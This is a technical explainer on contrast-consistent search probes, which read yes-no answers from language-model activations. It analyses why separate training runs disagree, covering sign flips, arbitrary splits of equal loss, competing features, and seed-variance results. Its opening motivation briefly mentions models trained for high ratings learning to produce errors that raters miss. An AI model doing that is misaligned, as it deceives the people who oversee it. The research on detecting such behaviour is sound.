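# Run-to-run instability of contrast-consistent search probes

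## How contrast-consistent search trains a probe, and where chance enters

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activations without labeled examples. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a way to answer yes-no questions from those activations instead of from the text the model writes. They worried that the text can be wrong despite human supervision, because a model trained to imitate people learns their mistakes, and a model trained for high ratings can learn to produce errors that the raters miss. In their tests, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers were 67.2% correct after a correction for bias toward one option, and a classifier trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%.

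Each CCS training run starts from a random vector, so two runs with the same questions, language model and settings may end in different classifiers. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS from 30 starting points on each of nine datasets. On some datasets all 30 runs reached practically the same accuracy, while on others the result depended heavily on the starting point. One possible explanation is that the activations contain several ways of sorting statements into two groups that satisfy the training objective, so each run finds a real pattern but not always the same one. Another is that there is one good solution that some runs fail to reach.

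### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. In GPT-J, one of the models Burns and colleagues tested, this vector has 4,096 coordinates. They used the last token's activation in the last layer unless they stated otherwise.

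A linear probe turns such a vector into a probability. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here φ(x) is the activation for the text x, θ is the vector of weights, and b is a constant called the bias. The probe's direction is θ with its length ignored. Training changes only θ and b, not the language model.

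An ordinary probe needs examples with known answers. CCS instead uses contrast pairs. For example, the question "Are cats mammals?" is written once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with the answer "No" (x⁻). One of these texts is true and the other false, and CCS uses this fact without anyone labelling which is which. For a film review, the two endings might be "positive" and "negative".

### Subtracting the group means

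The two texts in a pair differ in whether they are true and in their last word, and the difference in the last word is much easier to find. A probe that gave probability 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would answer "Yes" to every question, yet it would be perfectly confident and its two probabilities would sum to one for every pair.

To block this solution, Burns and colleagues compute the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts, μ⁺, and of all the "No" texts, μ⁻, and subtract each from its own group:

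φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

After this step, the average of θ · φ̃ is zero in both groups for every θ, so no linear probe can score the "Yes" texts higher on average than the "No" texts.

In a made-up example with a single coordinate, subtracting the group means removes the effect of the last word but keeps the effect of truth. Suppose the last word contributes +5 for "Yes" and −5 for "No", and truth contributes +0.3 for a true text and −0.3 for a false one. "Are cats mammals? Yes" then has the value 5.3, and "Are cats mammals? No" has −5.3. For a question whose correct answer is "No", the "Yes" text has the value 4.7 and the "No" text has −4.7. If both kinds of question are equally common, the mean is 5 for the "Yes" texts and −5 for the "No" texts. Subtracting each group's mean leaves +0.3 for the true texts and −0.3 for the false ones.

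The example depends on that balance. If the correct answer were "Yes" every time, the means would be 5.3 and −5.3, and subtracting them would leave nothing. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the balance, using solutions to school mathematics problems and the model Llama 3.1 8B. CCS did significantly worse when every training solution was correct, as expected. When every solution was incorrect, it did about as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers and is not predicted by the argument above.

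Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, dividing by the average length of a group's vectors times the square root of the number of coordinates, but they consider this less essential than the subtraction. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, instead divide by each group's standard deviation. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, a set of notes on the original software, points out that the released code rescales whole vectors rather than single coordinates, and that it normalizes the data before setting aside the test questions.

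### The two losses and the prediction rule

Write p⁺ for the probability that the probe assigns to the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the probability it assigns to the "No" text. The first term of the training objective penalizes pairs whose probabilities do not sum to one:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

On its own this term has a useless solution, a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The second term makes that solution expensive:

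confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The confidence loss is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. A useless probe that assigns zero probability to both statements in every pair also has zero confidence loss, but its consistency loss is then at the maximum of 1. CCS adds the two losses and averages the sum over all contrast pairs.

Once training is over, there are two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", namely p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. They need not match exactly, so the prediction rule takes their average:

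p̃ = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

Suppose a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.3. The consistency loss is (0.8 − (1 − 0.3))² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, and the total is 0.10. The averaged prediction is ½ (0.8 + (1 − 0.3)) = 0.75. Predictions above 0.5 count as one answer, in this example "Yes". The table compares this pair with other invented examples.

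| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.975 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The row with 0.40 twice is a useful benchmark. The post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* shows that 0.20 is the lowest loss a probe can reach if it gives every text the same probability. A probe with a higher loss does worse on its training objective than the best one that ignores its input.

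The prediction rule has a simpler form than the formula suggests. The average p̃ exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Because σ always increases with its input, that happens exactly when

θ · [φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)] > 0

The bias b cancels, and the length of θ does not affect the sign, so the answer to a question depends only on the probe's direction and the difference between the two activations. The clustering methods use the same difference. The loss does not determine which of the two groups of answers means "true", and Burns and colleagues score a probe by whichever assignment gives the higher accuracy.

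### Training and the ten-run rule

Burns and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They appended a constant 1 to every activation, so that the bias b became one more weight in θ. The released code draws the starting θ from a Gaussian distribution and rescales it to length one. The bias is part of this draw, which *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* calls "weird".

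AdamW, a standard optimizer, then adjusts the weights. It repeatedly moves them a small step in a direction that should lower the loss, while also shrinking them slightly. The learning rate, which controls the step size, is 0.01. Burns and colleagues report choosing this value because it consistently led to a low loss. Training runs for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

They then repeat the procedure, for ten runs in all, and keep only the run with the lowest loss. This selection needs no labels because the loss is computed without them. They repeat the procedure because the CCS objective is non-convex. It can have several local minima, and the one an optimizer reaches can depend on where it starts. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) attributes the dependence of results on the seed to this non-convexity, describes repeating runs and selecting by loss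 as best practice, and also uses ten runs.

The rule affects how to read published numbers, because the accuracy of a selected run can be stable even when the accuracy of single runs is not. Suppose one run in five reaches the lowest minimum of the loss. The chance that ten independent runs all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the selected probe comes from that minimum almost nine times in ten. The rule stabilizes accuracy only to the extent that loss and accuracy are correlated. If two minima have equal loss but lead to different answers, the rule gives no basis for preferring one, and which one is selected depends on chance.

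A probe's loss can also be higher on new questions than on the training questions. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports probes whose loss on test questions was sometimes above the benchmark of 0.20, although their accuracy remained high. These probes had overfitted to peculiarities of the training questions, so a slightly lower training loss is weak evidence that one run is better than another.

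In full-batch training, every optimizer step uses all the contrast pairs, so the starting vector is the only random element. The same starting vector then gives the same probe, apart from rounding differences between machines. Training on small random batches would add a second source of chance, the order of the pairs.

A "seed" is the number that fixes a program's random choices, but papers differ in which choices it covers. Schouten and Bloem vary only the starting vector across their 30 seeds, as do Farquhar and colleagues across their 50. In other papers, a new seed may also change which questions are sampled or which are used for training, in which case the spread between seeds combines the effects of the data and the starting vector. To find out how few contrast pairs CCS needs, Burns and colleagues drew samples of 1, 2, 4 and more pairs, 32 times for each size, so those trials also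 differ in their data. The standard deviations they report next to their main accuracies measure the spread across differently worded prompts, not across repeated trials.

### Three senses in which runs agree

Two runs can agree in accuracy, in their answers to individual questions, or in direction.

Accuracy is the easiest measure to report and the least informative. Suppose two probes each answer 80 of 100 yes-no questions correctly. If they are wrong on the same 20, they give the same answer to all 100 questions. If their errors do not overlap, they disagree on the 40 questions that one of them gets wrong and agree on the other 60. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68 questions on average, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

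Equal accuracy implies similar answers when the accuracy is high, but much less so when it is low. Two probes that are each right on 95 of 100 questions must agree on at least 90, while two that are each right on 60 may agree on as few as 20. On datasets where CCS performs poorly, equal accuracy is therefore the weakest evidence that two runs have found the same thing.

Counting the questions on which two probes give the same answer is a stricter test, and it needs no labels. Two probes can split the questions identically but with "true" and "false" swapped, so one has to allow for this before counting.

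Agreement in direction is stricter still. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two probes with the same direction always give the same answers, because direction is the only part of the probe that affects the answers, but probes with different directions can also give the same answers. The discussion under *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* gives a simple case in which all the positive examples lie at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and all the negative ones at (−1, −1, …, −1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate and one that uses only the second both separate the examples perfectly, so they give identical answers even though their directions are perpendicular.

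Two probes with a high cosine similarity can still give different answers. At a similarity of 0.9, the angle between their directions is about 26 degrees. If the differences between paired activations pointed evenly in all directions, the probes would disagree on about one question in seven. Real activations are far from evenly spread, so the true rate could be much lower or higher, and only comparing the probes' answers can establish it.

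Whether runs need to agree in direction or only in their answers depends on what the probe is for. Collin Burns, the first author of the original paper, hoped that a language model represents only a few truth-like features, such as what it treats as true and what a human would say, so that a little extra information would be enough to pick out the right one. That hope weakens if runs with equally low loss give different answers, because each is a further candidate, but it suffers little if only their directions differ. Burns made this distinction himself in a reply to *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, arguing that a great many planes can divide two well-separated clusters in a space of many dimensions. In a post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that the candidates are few, because a capable model may represent the knowledge of many simulated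 speakers in much the same way as its own, but they add that they have no solid empirical evidence against Burns's hope.

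## What the loss function leaves undetermined

Some disagreement between runs comes from the loss function itself, regardless of the language model or dataset, because different probes can have exactly the same loss. Many such ties can be found with a few lines of algebra.

### Reversing a probe

Replacing θ by −θ and b by −b reverses a linear probe. Every probability p becomes 1 − p, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), and the probe now answers every question the other way. The consistency loss stays the same:

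[(1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1]² = [1 − p⁺ − p⁻]² = [p⁺ + p⁻ − 1]²

The confidence loss can change. In the original version by Burns and colleagues it is the square of the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻, so it rewards a probability near 0 but not one near 1. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason for this downward bias and remove it with a symmetric version, which Schouten and Bloem also use:

symmetric confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)]²

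Reversing the probe only swaps these four numbers around, so the smallest stays the same. A probe and its reverse therefore have the same symmetric loss on every pair and every dataset. The table shows the difference for a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, which become 0.1 and 0.7 after reversal.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Original confidence loss | Original total | Symmetric total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
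| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For a single pair, the original loss of a probe minus that of its reverse is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1) × (1 − |p⁺ − p⁻|)

In the example, the difference is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. It is positive if the two probabilities sum to more than one, negative if they sum to less, and zero if they sum to exactly one. A probe that has learned to be consistent therefore has nearly the same original loss in both orientations. Any small difference that remains is unrelated to truth, because the formula has no term for which text is true.

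Exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ does not change the original loss. If the two activations in every pair are exact opposites, replacing θ with −θ while keeping b exchanges p⁺ and p⁻ in every pair, which reverses all the answers but leaves the loss the same. In real data the pairs are not exact opposites, and the original loss can favor one sign of θ only to the extent that they differ from exact opposites.

### The best constant answer

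The benchmark loss of 0.20 comes from a probe that ignores its input. If such a probe outputs k for every text, its original loss is

k² + (2k − 1)² = 5k² − 4k + 1

The slope of this curve is 10k − 4, which is zero at k = 0.4, where the loss is 0.8 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.2. (The footnote in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* has the same result but misprints the second term as (2k² − 1)².) Because the loss is symmetric, it is equally low at k = 0.6.

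A linear probe gives the constant answer 0.4 if θ is zero and b is about −0.41. Training should not get stuck there. If a small change in θ raises one probability in a pair from 0.4 to 0.4 + e and lowers the other to 0.4 − e, their sum is still 0.8, so the consistency loss does not change, while the confidence loss falls from 0.16 to (0.4 − e)². In real pairs the two changes are not exactly opposite, but because the group means have been subtracted, they cancel on average, at least for small changes. Moving θ along any direction in which paired activations differ therefore reduces the loss, so a run that ends at the constant answer has stopped too early.

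### Scoring and comparing probes of unknown sign

Researchers usually choose the sign using the test labels, as Burns and colleagues do when they report the higher of the two possible accuracies. Canavan and colleagues still do this, choosing the sign that gives the higher AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one.

This rule hides sign flips. A run with 90% accuracy and a run with 10% accuracy both get a score of 90%. The rule also turns every score below 50% into one above 50%, so pure guessing on 400 test questions would score about 52% on average. Untrained probes score well above that, since their answers are not independent guesses. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* describes the rule as extracting one bit from the test labels. If the sign is chosen separately for each test set, the rule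 extracts one bit per test set, and a probe whose "true" means "false" on a second dataset is not penalized.

Schouten and Bloem do not follow the rule in this form. They report accuracies as low as 45% for some runs, so they must choose the sign another way, perhaps using the training questions. A sign flip on a difficult dataset could therefore appear in their results as a difference in accuracy.

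Unaligned signs distort comparisons of direction too. If ten runs all find the same axis, five in each orientation, then 20 of the 45 pairs of runs have a cosine similarity of 1 and 25 have −1. The average is −0.11, which wrongly suggests that the runs found unrelated directions. Taking absolute values first gives the correct average of 1. This adds little spurious similarity in high-dimensional spaces, since the absolute cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions averages only about 0.012.

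Averaging the probes is worse, because θ and −θ sum to zero, and averaging their probabilities gives 0.5 for every text. One remedy, which needs no labels, is to pick a reference run and reverse every probe that disagrees with it on more than half of the questions. This fails only for probes that agree with the reference on about half of the questions, because neither sign would make them agree with it.

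### Ways to fix the sign

Burns and colleagues describe in an appendix how logic could identify the "true" group without labels. Suppose a probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" in different groups. If the groups correspond to truth, exactly one of the two statements is true. Their conjunction, "Cats are mammals and cats are reptiles", must then be false, and their disjunction, which uses "or" instead of "and", must be true. The "false" group is therefore the one that contains the conjunction. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions in a similar way to make CCS fully unsupervised.

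The method works only if the probe can classify compound statements correctly. *CCS on Compound Sentences* reports tests on answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Probes trained on simple statements classified about 75% of conjunctions correctly with both Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, compared with 57–58% for untrained probes. They classified 64% of disjunctions correctly with Llama 2 and 61% with Llama 3, compared with 56% and 55% for untrained probes. Probes trained with labels reached about 97% on both kinds of statement, so the activations contain the information. The post suggests that the probes did worse on disjunctions because "or" may or may not include the case where both parts are true.

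At 75% accuracy, a majority vote over a few dozen conjunctions would usually give the right sign if the errors are independent. They may not be, because a probe that follows some feature other than truth could put nearly all conjunctions in the same group for reasons unrelated to logic. Disjunctions should land in the opposite group, so they would be a useful check, but accuracy on them is low enough to make it a weak one for now.

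A simpler solution is to choose the sign using a handful of labeled questions. If a probe's split matches the truth on 80% of questions, a majority vote over five labeled questions picks the wrong sign about 6% of the time, and a vote over eleven does so about 1% of the time. If the split matches on only 60%, a vote over eleven still picks the wrong sign about a quarter of the time. Poorer probes therefore need more labels, although their sign also matters less.

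### Any split of the questions can have the lowest loss

A sign flip reverses all the answers at once. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss leaves far more open than that. Their first theorem concerns any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q, however arbitrary. It states that the probe defined by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

has the lowest possible CCS loss and that its averaged prediction is h(q).

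The proof consists of inserting this probe into the formulas:

- consistency loss = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0
- confidence loss = [min(h(q), 1 − h(q))]² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0
- averaged prediction = ½ [h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))] = h(q)

For example, let h be 1 if a question contains an odd number of letters and 0 otherwise. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 1. These answers are perfectly consistent and confident, but they don't depend on whether cats are mammals. There are 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to assign 0 or 1 to each of 600 training questions, and all of them have a loss of zero.

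A loss of zero is an extreme case, since σ never outputs exactly 0 or 1. The second theorem uses the symmetric loss and covers probes with nonzero loss. For any probe p and any rule g, there is another probe p′ that has exactly the same loss as p and answers every question according to g. This new probe keeps both of p's probabilities on the questions where p agrees with g, and replaces each with one minus its value on the rest.

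The proof applies a sign flip to one question at a time, reversing the answer exactly where p disagreed with g (leaving aside predictions of exactly 0.5). A flip never changes the symmetric loss of a pair, so the total loss stays the same. For example, flipping a pair with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3 gives 0.2 and 0.7. The answer changes from "Yes" to "No", but the symmetric loss is 0.05 both times. A low loss, whether zero or just small, is therefore no evidence for one set of answers over another.

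These results undermine the original motivation for CCS, that truth satisfies consistency properties few other features satisfy. They do not show that CCS finds arbitrary features in practice. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems prove that probes for arbitrary features exist, but not that these probes can be linear or that training reaches them. Which probe a run reaches depends on the prompt, the language model and the optimizer, so the researchers ran experiments to see which features CCS finds.

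### How a feature of the question can enter a linear probe

To reach a low loss, the probe in the first theorem has to combine h with the last word of the text, giving a high probability to "Yes" texts where h is 1 and to "No" texts where h is 0. A probe that output h alone would give both texts in a pair the same value, either 1 or 0, and its consistency loss would be 1. A linear probe can combine h with the last word only if the activations contain that combination along some direction.

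Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how this can happen. They suppose that the language model represents two features and also has a separate direction for a function of both, such as whether exactly one is present. They cite earlier evidence that models do this.

Subtracting the group means does not remove such a direction. Suppose the combination contributes +1 to a "Yes" text if h is 1 and −1 if h is 0, with the signs reversed for "No" texts. If both values of h are equally common, the contribution averages zero within each group, so subtracting the mean does not change it. The combination therefore turns a property of the question that is identical in both texts into a difference between them, which a CCS probe can use just as it can use truth.

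### What a linear probe can fit when dimensions are plentiful

A linear probe can also match arbitrary splits for a less interesting reason, namely that it has many weights and few examples. Take n questions and any split that puts m of them in group 1 and the rest in group 0, with at least one question in each. Ask for weights θ that produce these scores θ · φ̃(x), where s is a positive number:

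- group 1: s(n − m) for the "Yes" text and −s(n − m) for the "No" text
- group 0: −sm for the "Yes" text and sm for the "No" text

With b = 0, the two probabilities in each pair sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero. Raising s brings the confidence loss arbitrarily close to zero.

Subtracting the group means forces the scores in each group of texts to sum to zero. The chosen scores meet this condition because m × s(n − m) − (n − m) × sm = 0. If the 2n activation vectors have no linear dependences beyond those created by the mean subtraction, suitable weights exist whenever the activations have at least 2n − 2 dimensions. The mean subtraction excludes only the two splits that put every question on the same side.

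With 600 training questions and a single prompt, the guarantee requires 1,198 dimensions. GPT-J has 4,096, which is enough, but UnifiedQA, which Burns and colleagues also tested, has 1,024, which is slightly too few. Burns and colleagues usually trained on all of a dataset's prompts together, nine on average. That makes about 5,400 pairs, too many for the guarantee to hold even for GPT-J. It does hold in their experiments with a few contrast pairs and in later work that uses a single prompt and a modest number of questions.

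A probe that merely fits an arbitrary split of the training questions cannot be expected to give consistent, confident outputs on new ones, but a probe that finds a feature the language model really represents should. The loss on held-out questions can therefore be used to distinguish memorized splits from real features, but not to determine which of several real features is truth.

Even if all runs produce the same split, part of the probe's direction is undetermined when there are fewer training activation vectors than dimensions. Schouten and Bloem point out that researchers often train probes this way. Some directions are then perpendicular to every training activation, and moving θ along them changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. For GPT-J and 600 questions with one prompt, these directions span 2,898 of the 4,096 dimensions, and a random starting vector has on average 71%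 of its squared length in them.

Plain gradient descent would never change the part of θ orthogonal to all the training activations, because each step is a weighted sum of those activations. AdamW rescales each coordinate separately, so it does not preserve this leftover part exactly, but nothing in the loss makes the leftover parts of two runs more alike. These parts lower the cosine similarity between the runs and can change close decisions on new questions. Their effect depends on how large the rest of θ grows during training.

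### Two features of equal strength

The theorems treat all features alike, but for a linear probe of limited length some features have a much lower loss than others. Laurito and colleagues show why with a formula for variance. Let X and Y be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. After the group means have been subtracted,

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large if the scores are far from zero, which allows confident probabilities. The last is large if the two texts in a pair fall on opposite sides of zero, which makes the probabilities consistent. Directions along which paired activations differ strongly therefore tend to have a low CCS loss, whether the feature behind them is truth or something else.

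If two features are equally strong, a probe can achieve the same loss using either one. In a minimal example with two coordinates, u is +1 or −1 depending on whether the correct answer is "Yes" or "No", and v is +1 or −1 depending on some unrelated property. All four combinations are equally common. After normalization, the "Yes" text has the activation (u, v) and the "No" text has (−u, −v). The probe has b = 0 and a fixed length of 4, so only its angle can vary.

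A probe along the first axis has the weights (4, 0). Every text scores +4 or −4, which gives probabilities of 0.982 and 0.018. The consistency loss is zero and the confidence loss is 0.018², or about 0.0003. A probe along the second axis has the same loss, but it sorts the questions by v. The two probes agree on exactly half of the questions, and they still agree on half if one of them is reversed.

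A probe on the diagonal between the axes has weights (2.83, 2.83). If u and v are equal, the two texts score +5.66 and −5.66, and the loss is negligible. If u and v differ, their contributions cancel, both texts get a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.25. The average loss over all questions is 0.125.

| Angle from the first axis | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.0003 |
| 15° | 0.0016 |
| 30° | 0.018 |
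| 45° | 0.125 |
| 60° | 0.018 |
| 75° | 0.0016 |
| 90° | 0.0003 |

The loss therefore has two minima with a ridge between them, or four minima counting the reversed probes separately. Allowing b to vary lowers the ridge only to about 0.10, and gradient descent with small steps cannot cross it. A run that starts less than 45° from the first axis ends up sorting by u, and one that starts on the other side of the diagonal ends up sorting by v. With random starting angles, half the runs find each feature. All are fully trained and have the same loss, so keeping the run with the lowest loss would not help.

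The same example shows that a split can be fixed while the direction is not. Every probe less than 45° from the first axis gives the same answers as the probe on the axis. At length 4, the loss still differs between these probes, but the difference shrinks as the probes grow longer. At length 20, even a probe 30° from the axis has a loss below one millionth. Two runs that stop at different points could therefore have noticeably different directions but give identical answers.

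Equal strength is a special case. If v has half the strength of u, so that the "Yes" text has the activation (u, v/2), both axes are still minima at length 4, with a loss of 0.0003 on the u axis and 0.014 on the v axis. The ridge moves to about 63° from the u axis, so about 70% of random starts lead to u and 30% to v. Selecting the best of ten runs then almost always selects the stronger feature, which need not be truth. The chance that all ten runs end at the weaker feature is about one in 200,000.

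Schouten and Bloem found something similar in COPA, a dataset of questions about cause and effect. The two answer options often differ in sentiment as well as correctness, and the direction along which activations differed most consistently within pairs followed sentiment.

### Four causes of disagreement

Two runs on the same data can disagree for four reasons, and a different observation would reveal each of them.

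| Cause | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Sign flip | The runs give opposite answers to almost every question, and reversing one of them makes them agree. |
| Same split with a different boundary | Once the signs are aligned, the runs agree on almost all held-out questions, but their cosine similarity is well below 1. |
| A different feature | With signs aligned, the runs still disagree on many held-out questions, although both have a low loss there. Further runs reproduce the same few sets of answers. |
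| A poor or unfinished optimum | One run has a clearly higher training loss. If it is unfinished, more training lowers the loss and moves its answers toward those of the better run. |

Some indirect evidence suggests that different boundaries can do equally well. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that probes trained with other reasonable loss functions were about as accurate as CCS probes but did not have high cosine similarity to them. This is consistent with many boundaries splitting the examples the same way, but confirming it would require comparing the probes' individual answers.

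A run can find a different, real feature and still end at a poor optimum. In the example with unequal strengths, a run that sorts by v sits in a minimum with a higher loss, and more training would not move it. Computing the loss along the straight line between the two probes, after aligning their signs, can reveal this case. In the two-feature example, the loss rises to about 0.125 halfway between the axes, which shows that the runs are in separate minima. If the loss instead falls steadily from the worse probe to the better one, the worse run stopped before it had finished reducing the loss.

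If accuracy is scored with the better of the two signs, a sign flip doesn't change it, and a different boundary barely changes it when the split is the same. Large differences in this accuracy between runs therefore suggest that the probes learned different features or that optimization failed.

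## How much accuracy varies between runs

Schouten and Bloem measured this variation most directly, with 30 training runs on each of nine datasets. They used activations from layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta. Three of the datasets consist of short factual claims (comparisons, Spanish–English translations and the locations of cities). Amazon and IMDb contain reviews to classify as positive or negative. SNLI and RTE contain pairs of texts to classify by whether one follows from the other, COPA contains questions about cause and effect, and EntailmentBank is built from explanations of science questions.

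The table gives the accuracy in percent for probes that read the activation of the answer token, which comes just before the final period.

| Dataset | Mean ± standard deviation | Minimum | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Translations | 99 ± 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon | 93 ± 0 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| IMDb | 87 ± 0 | 86 | 87 | 88 |
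| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 84 | 86 | 87 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 49 | 86 | 90 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 51 | 55 | 68 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 46 | 50 | 61 |

For the datasets from comparisons down to IMDb, the best and worst runs differ by at most two percentage points, but on SNLI they differ by 41. The worst SNLI run does no better than guessing, while at least half of the runs score 86% or more. A sign flip cannot explain this gap, because reversing a probe with 86% accuracy would give 14%, and no run scored that low.

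COPA and RTE show the opposite pattern, with most runs close to chance and a few doing better. Accuracy on COPA occasionally reaches 68%, which Schouten and Bloem take as a hint that the language model is not the cause of the poor runs, since at least one direction in its activations separates the answers to some extent.

Runs can also agree because they all fail. When the probes read the period instead of the answer token, all 30 COPA runs scored between 47% and 52%. A small spread is therefore reassuring only if accuracy is high.

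### Why a mean and standard deviation mislead

The SNLI runs have a mean accuracy of 71 ± 14% and a median of 86%. At least half of them therefore scored above the range of 57% to 85%, which would contain about two thirds of the runs if accuracies followed a bell curve. There may be no runs near the mean.

A mean and standard deviation can still be informative if the runs fall into two groups. Suppose the good runs all have accuracy H, and a share f of the runs scores d points lower. The mean is then M = H − fd, and the standard deviation S satisfies S² = f(1 − f)d². Eliminating d gives

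f = (H − M)² / [(H − M)² + S²]

On EntailmentBank, for example, probes that read the period have a mean accuracy of 82 ± 16%, with a minimum of 48%, a median of 93% and a maximum of 94%. With H = 93, the formula gives f = 121 / (121 + 256), or about 0.32, so roughly one run in three failed. The failed runs averaged about 59%. The same calculation for SNLI on the answer token, with H = 86, suggests that about half of the runs failed.

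These shares are estimates, because accuracy also varies somewhat within the real groups. A list or histogram of all 30 accuracies would be better than any summary. If there is only room for a few numbers, the share of runs within a few points of the best one is more informative than the standard deviation.

### Two sets of figures that do not agree

Schouten and Bloem report the means in one table and the minima, medians and maxima in another, and the two tables cannot describe the same 30 runs. For EntailmentBank on the answer token, the mean of 79 is below the minimum of 84. For IMDb on the period token, the standard deviation is 7 in one table, but the range is only 87 to 89 in the other. Other mismatches are about a point, such as a mean of 93 and a minimum of 94 for Amazon.

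The SNLI figures are also doubtful. A mean can never be more than one standard deviation from the median, but the reported mean and median differ by 15 points and the standard deviation is 14, which is possible only if the figures were rounded.

The tables may come from separate batches of runs, which would be enough to explain the difference on IMDb. If 29 runs score 88% and one scores 49%, the mean is 86.7 and the standard deviation is 7.0, which matches the reported 87 ± 7. A failure that happens once in 30 runs could easily be missing from a second batch.

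Chance is a poor explanation for the EntailmentBank results. A result of 79 ± 10 requires at least four of the 30 runs to score below 84%. If four in 30 runs fail in this way, the probability that another 30 include no failure is about 1.4%. A difference between the batches, perhaps in the data or the training settings, seems more likely.

The broad contrast holds despite these problems, because both tables show stable results on comparisons, translations and cities, and unstable results on SNLI and RTE. It is unclear from the tables whether CCS is stable on EntailmentBank with the answer token, or how often it fails on IMDb with the period token.

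### What each part of the loss contributes to stability

Schouten and Bloem also trained probes with only one of the two loss terms, using five datasets on which full CCS had done well.

| Dataset | Full CCS | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 |
| Translations | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 |
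| Amazon | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 |
| IMDb | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 |

The consistency loss alone gives poor and unstable probes. This makes sense because activations barely vary along many directions, and a probe of limited length along any of them outputs about 0.5 for every text, which is useless. Many starting vectors lead to such probes, and the consistency loss barely penalizes them.

The confidence loss accounts for most of the probe's accuracy. It pushes the probe toward directions along which the activations vary a lot, and on these datasets truth is often one of those directions. On translations, cities and IMDb, however, the runs agree only when the consistency loss is used as well.

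The loss does not determine the part of θ that is perpendicular to every training activation. In the same experiment, Schouten and Bloem removed this part and fixed the length of θ at one. Full CCS then scored 94 ± 0 on Amazon and 87 ± 1 on IMDb, almost the same as before. The undetermined part of θ therefore does little harm to accuracy on easy datasets. Schouten and Bloem did not repeat the test on SNLI or the other datasets where runs disagree.

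### Fifty runs on ordinary prompts

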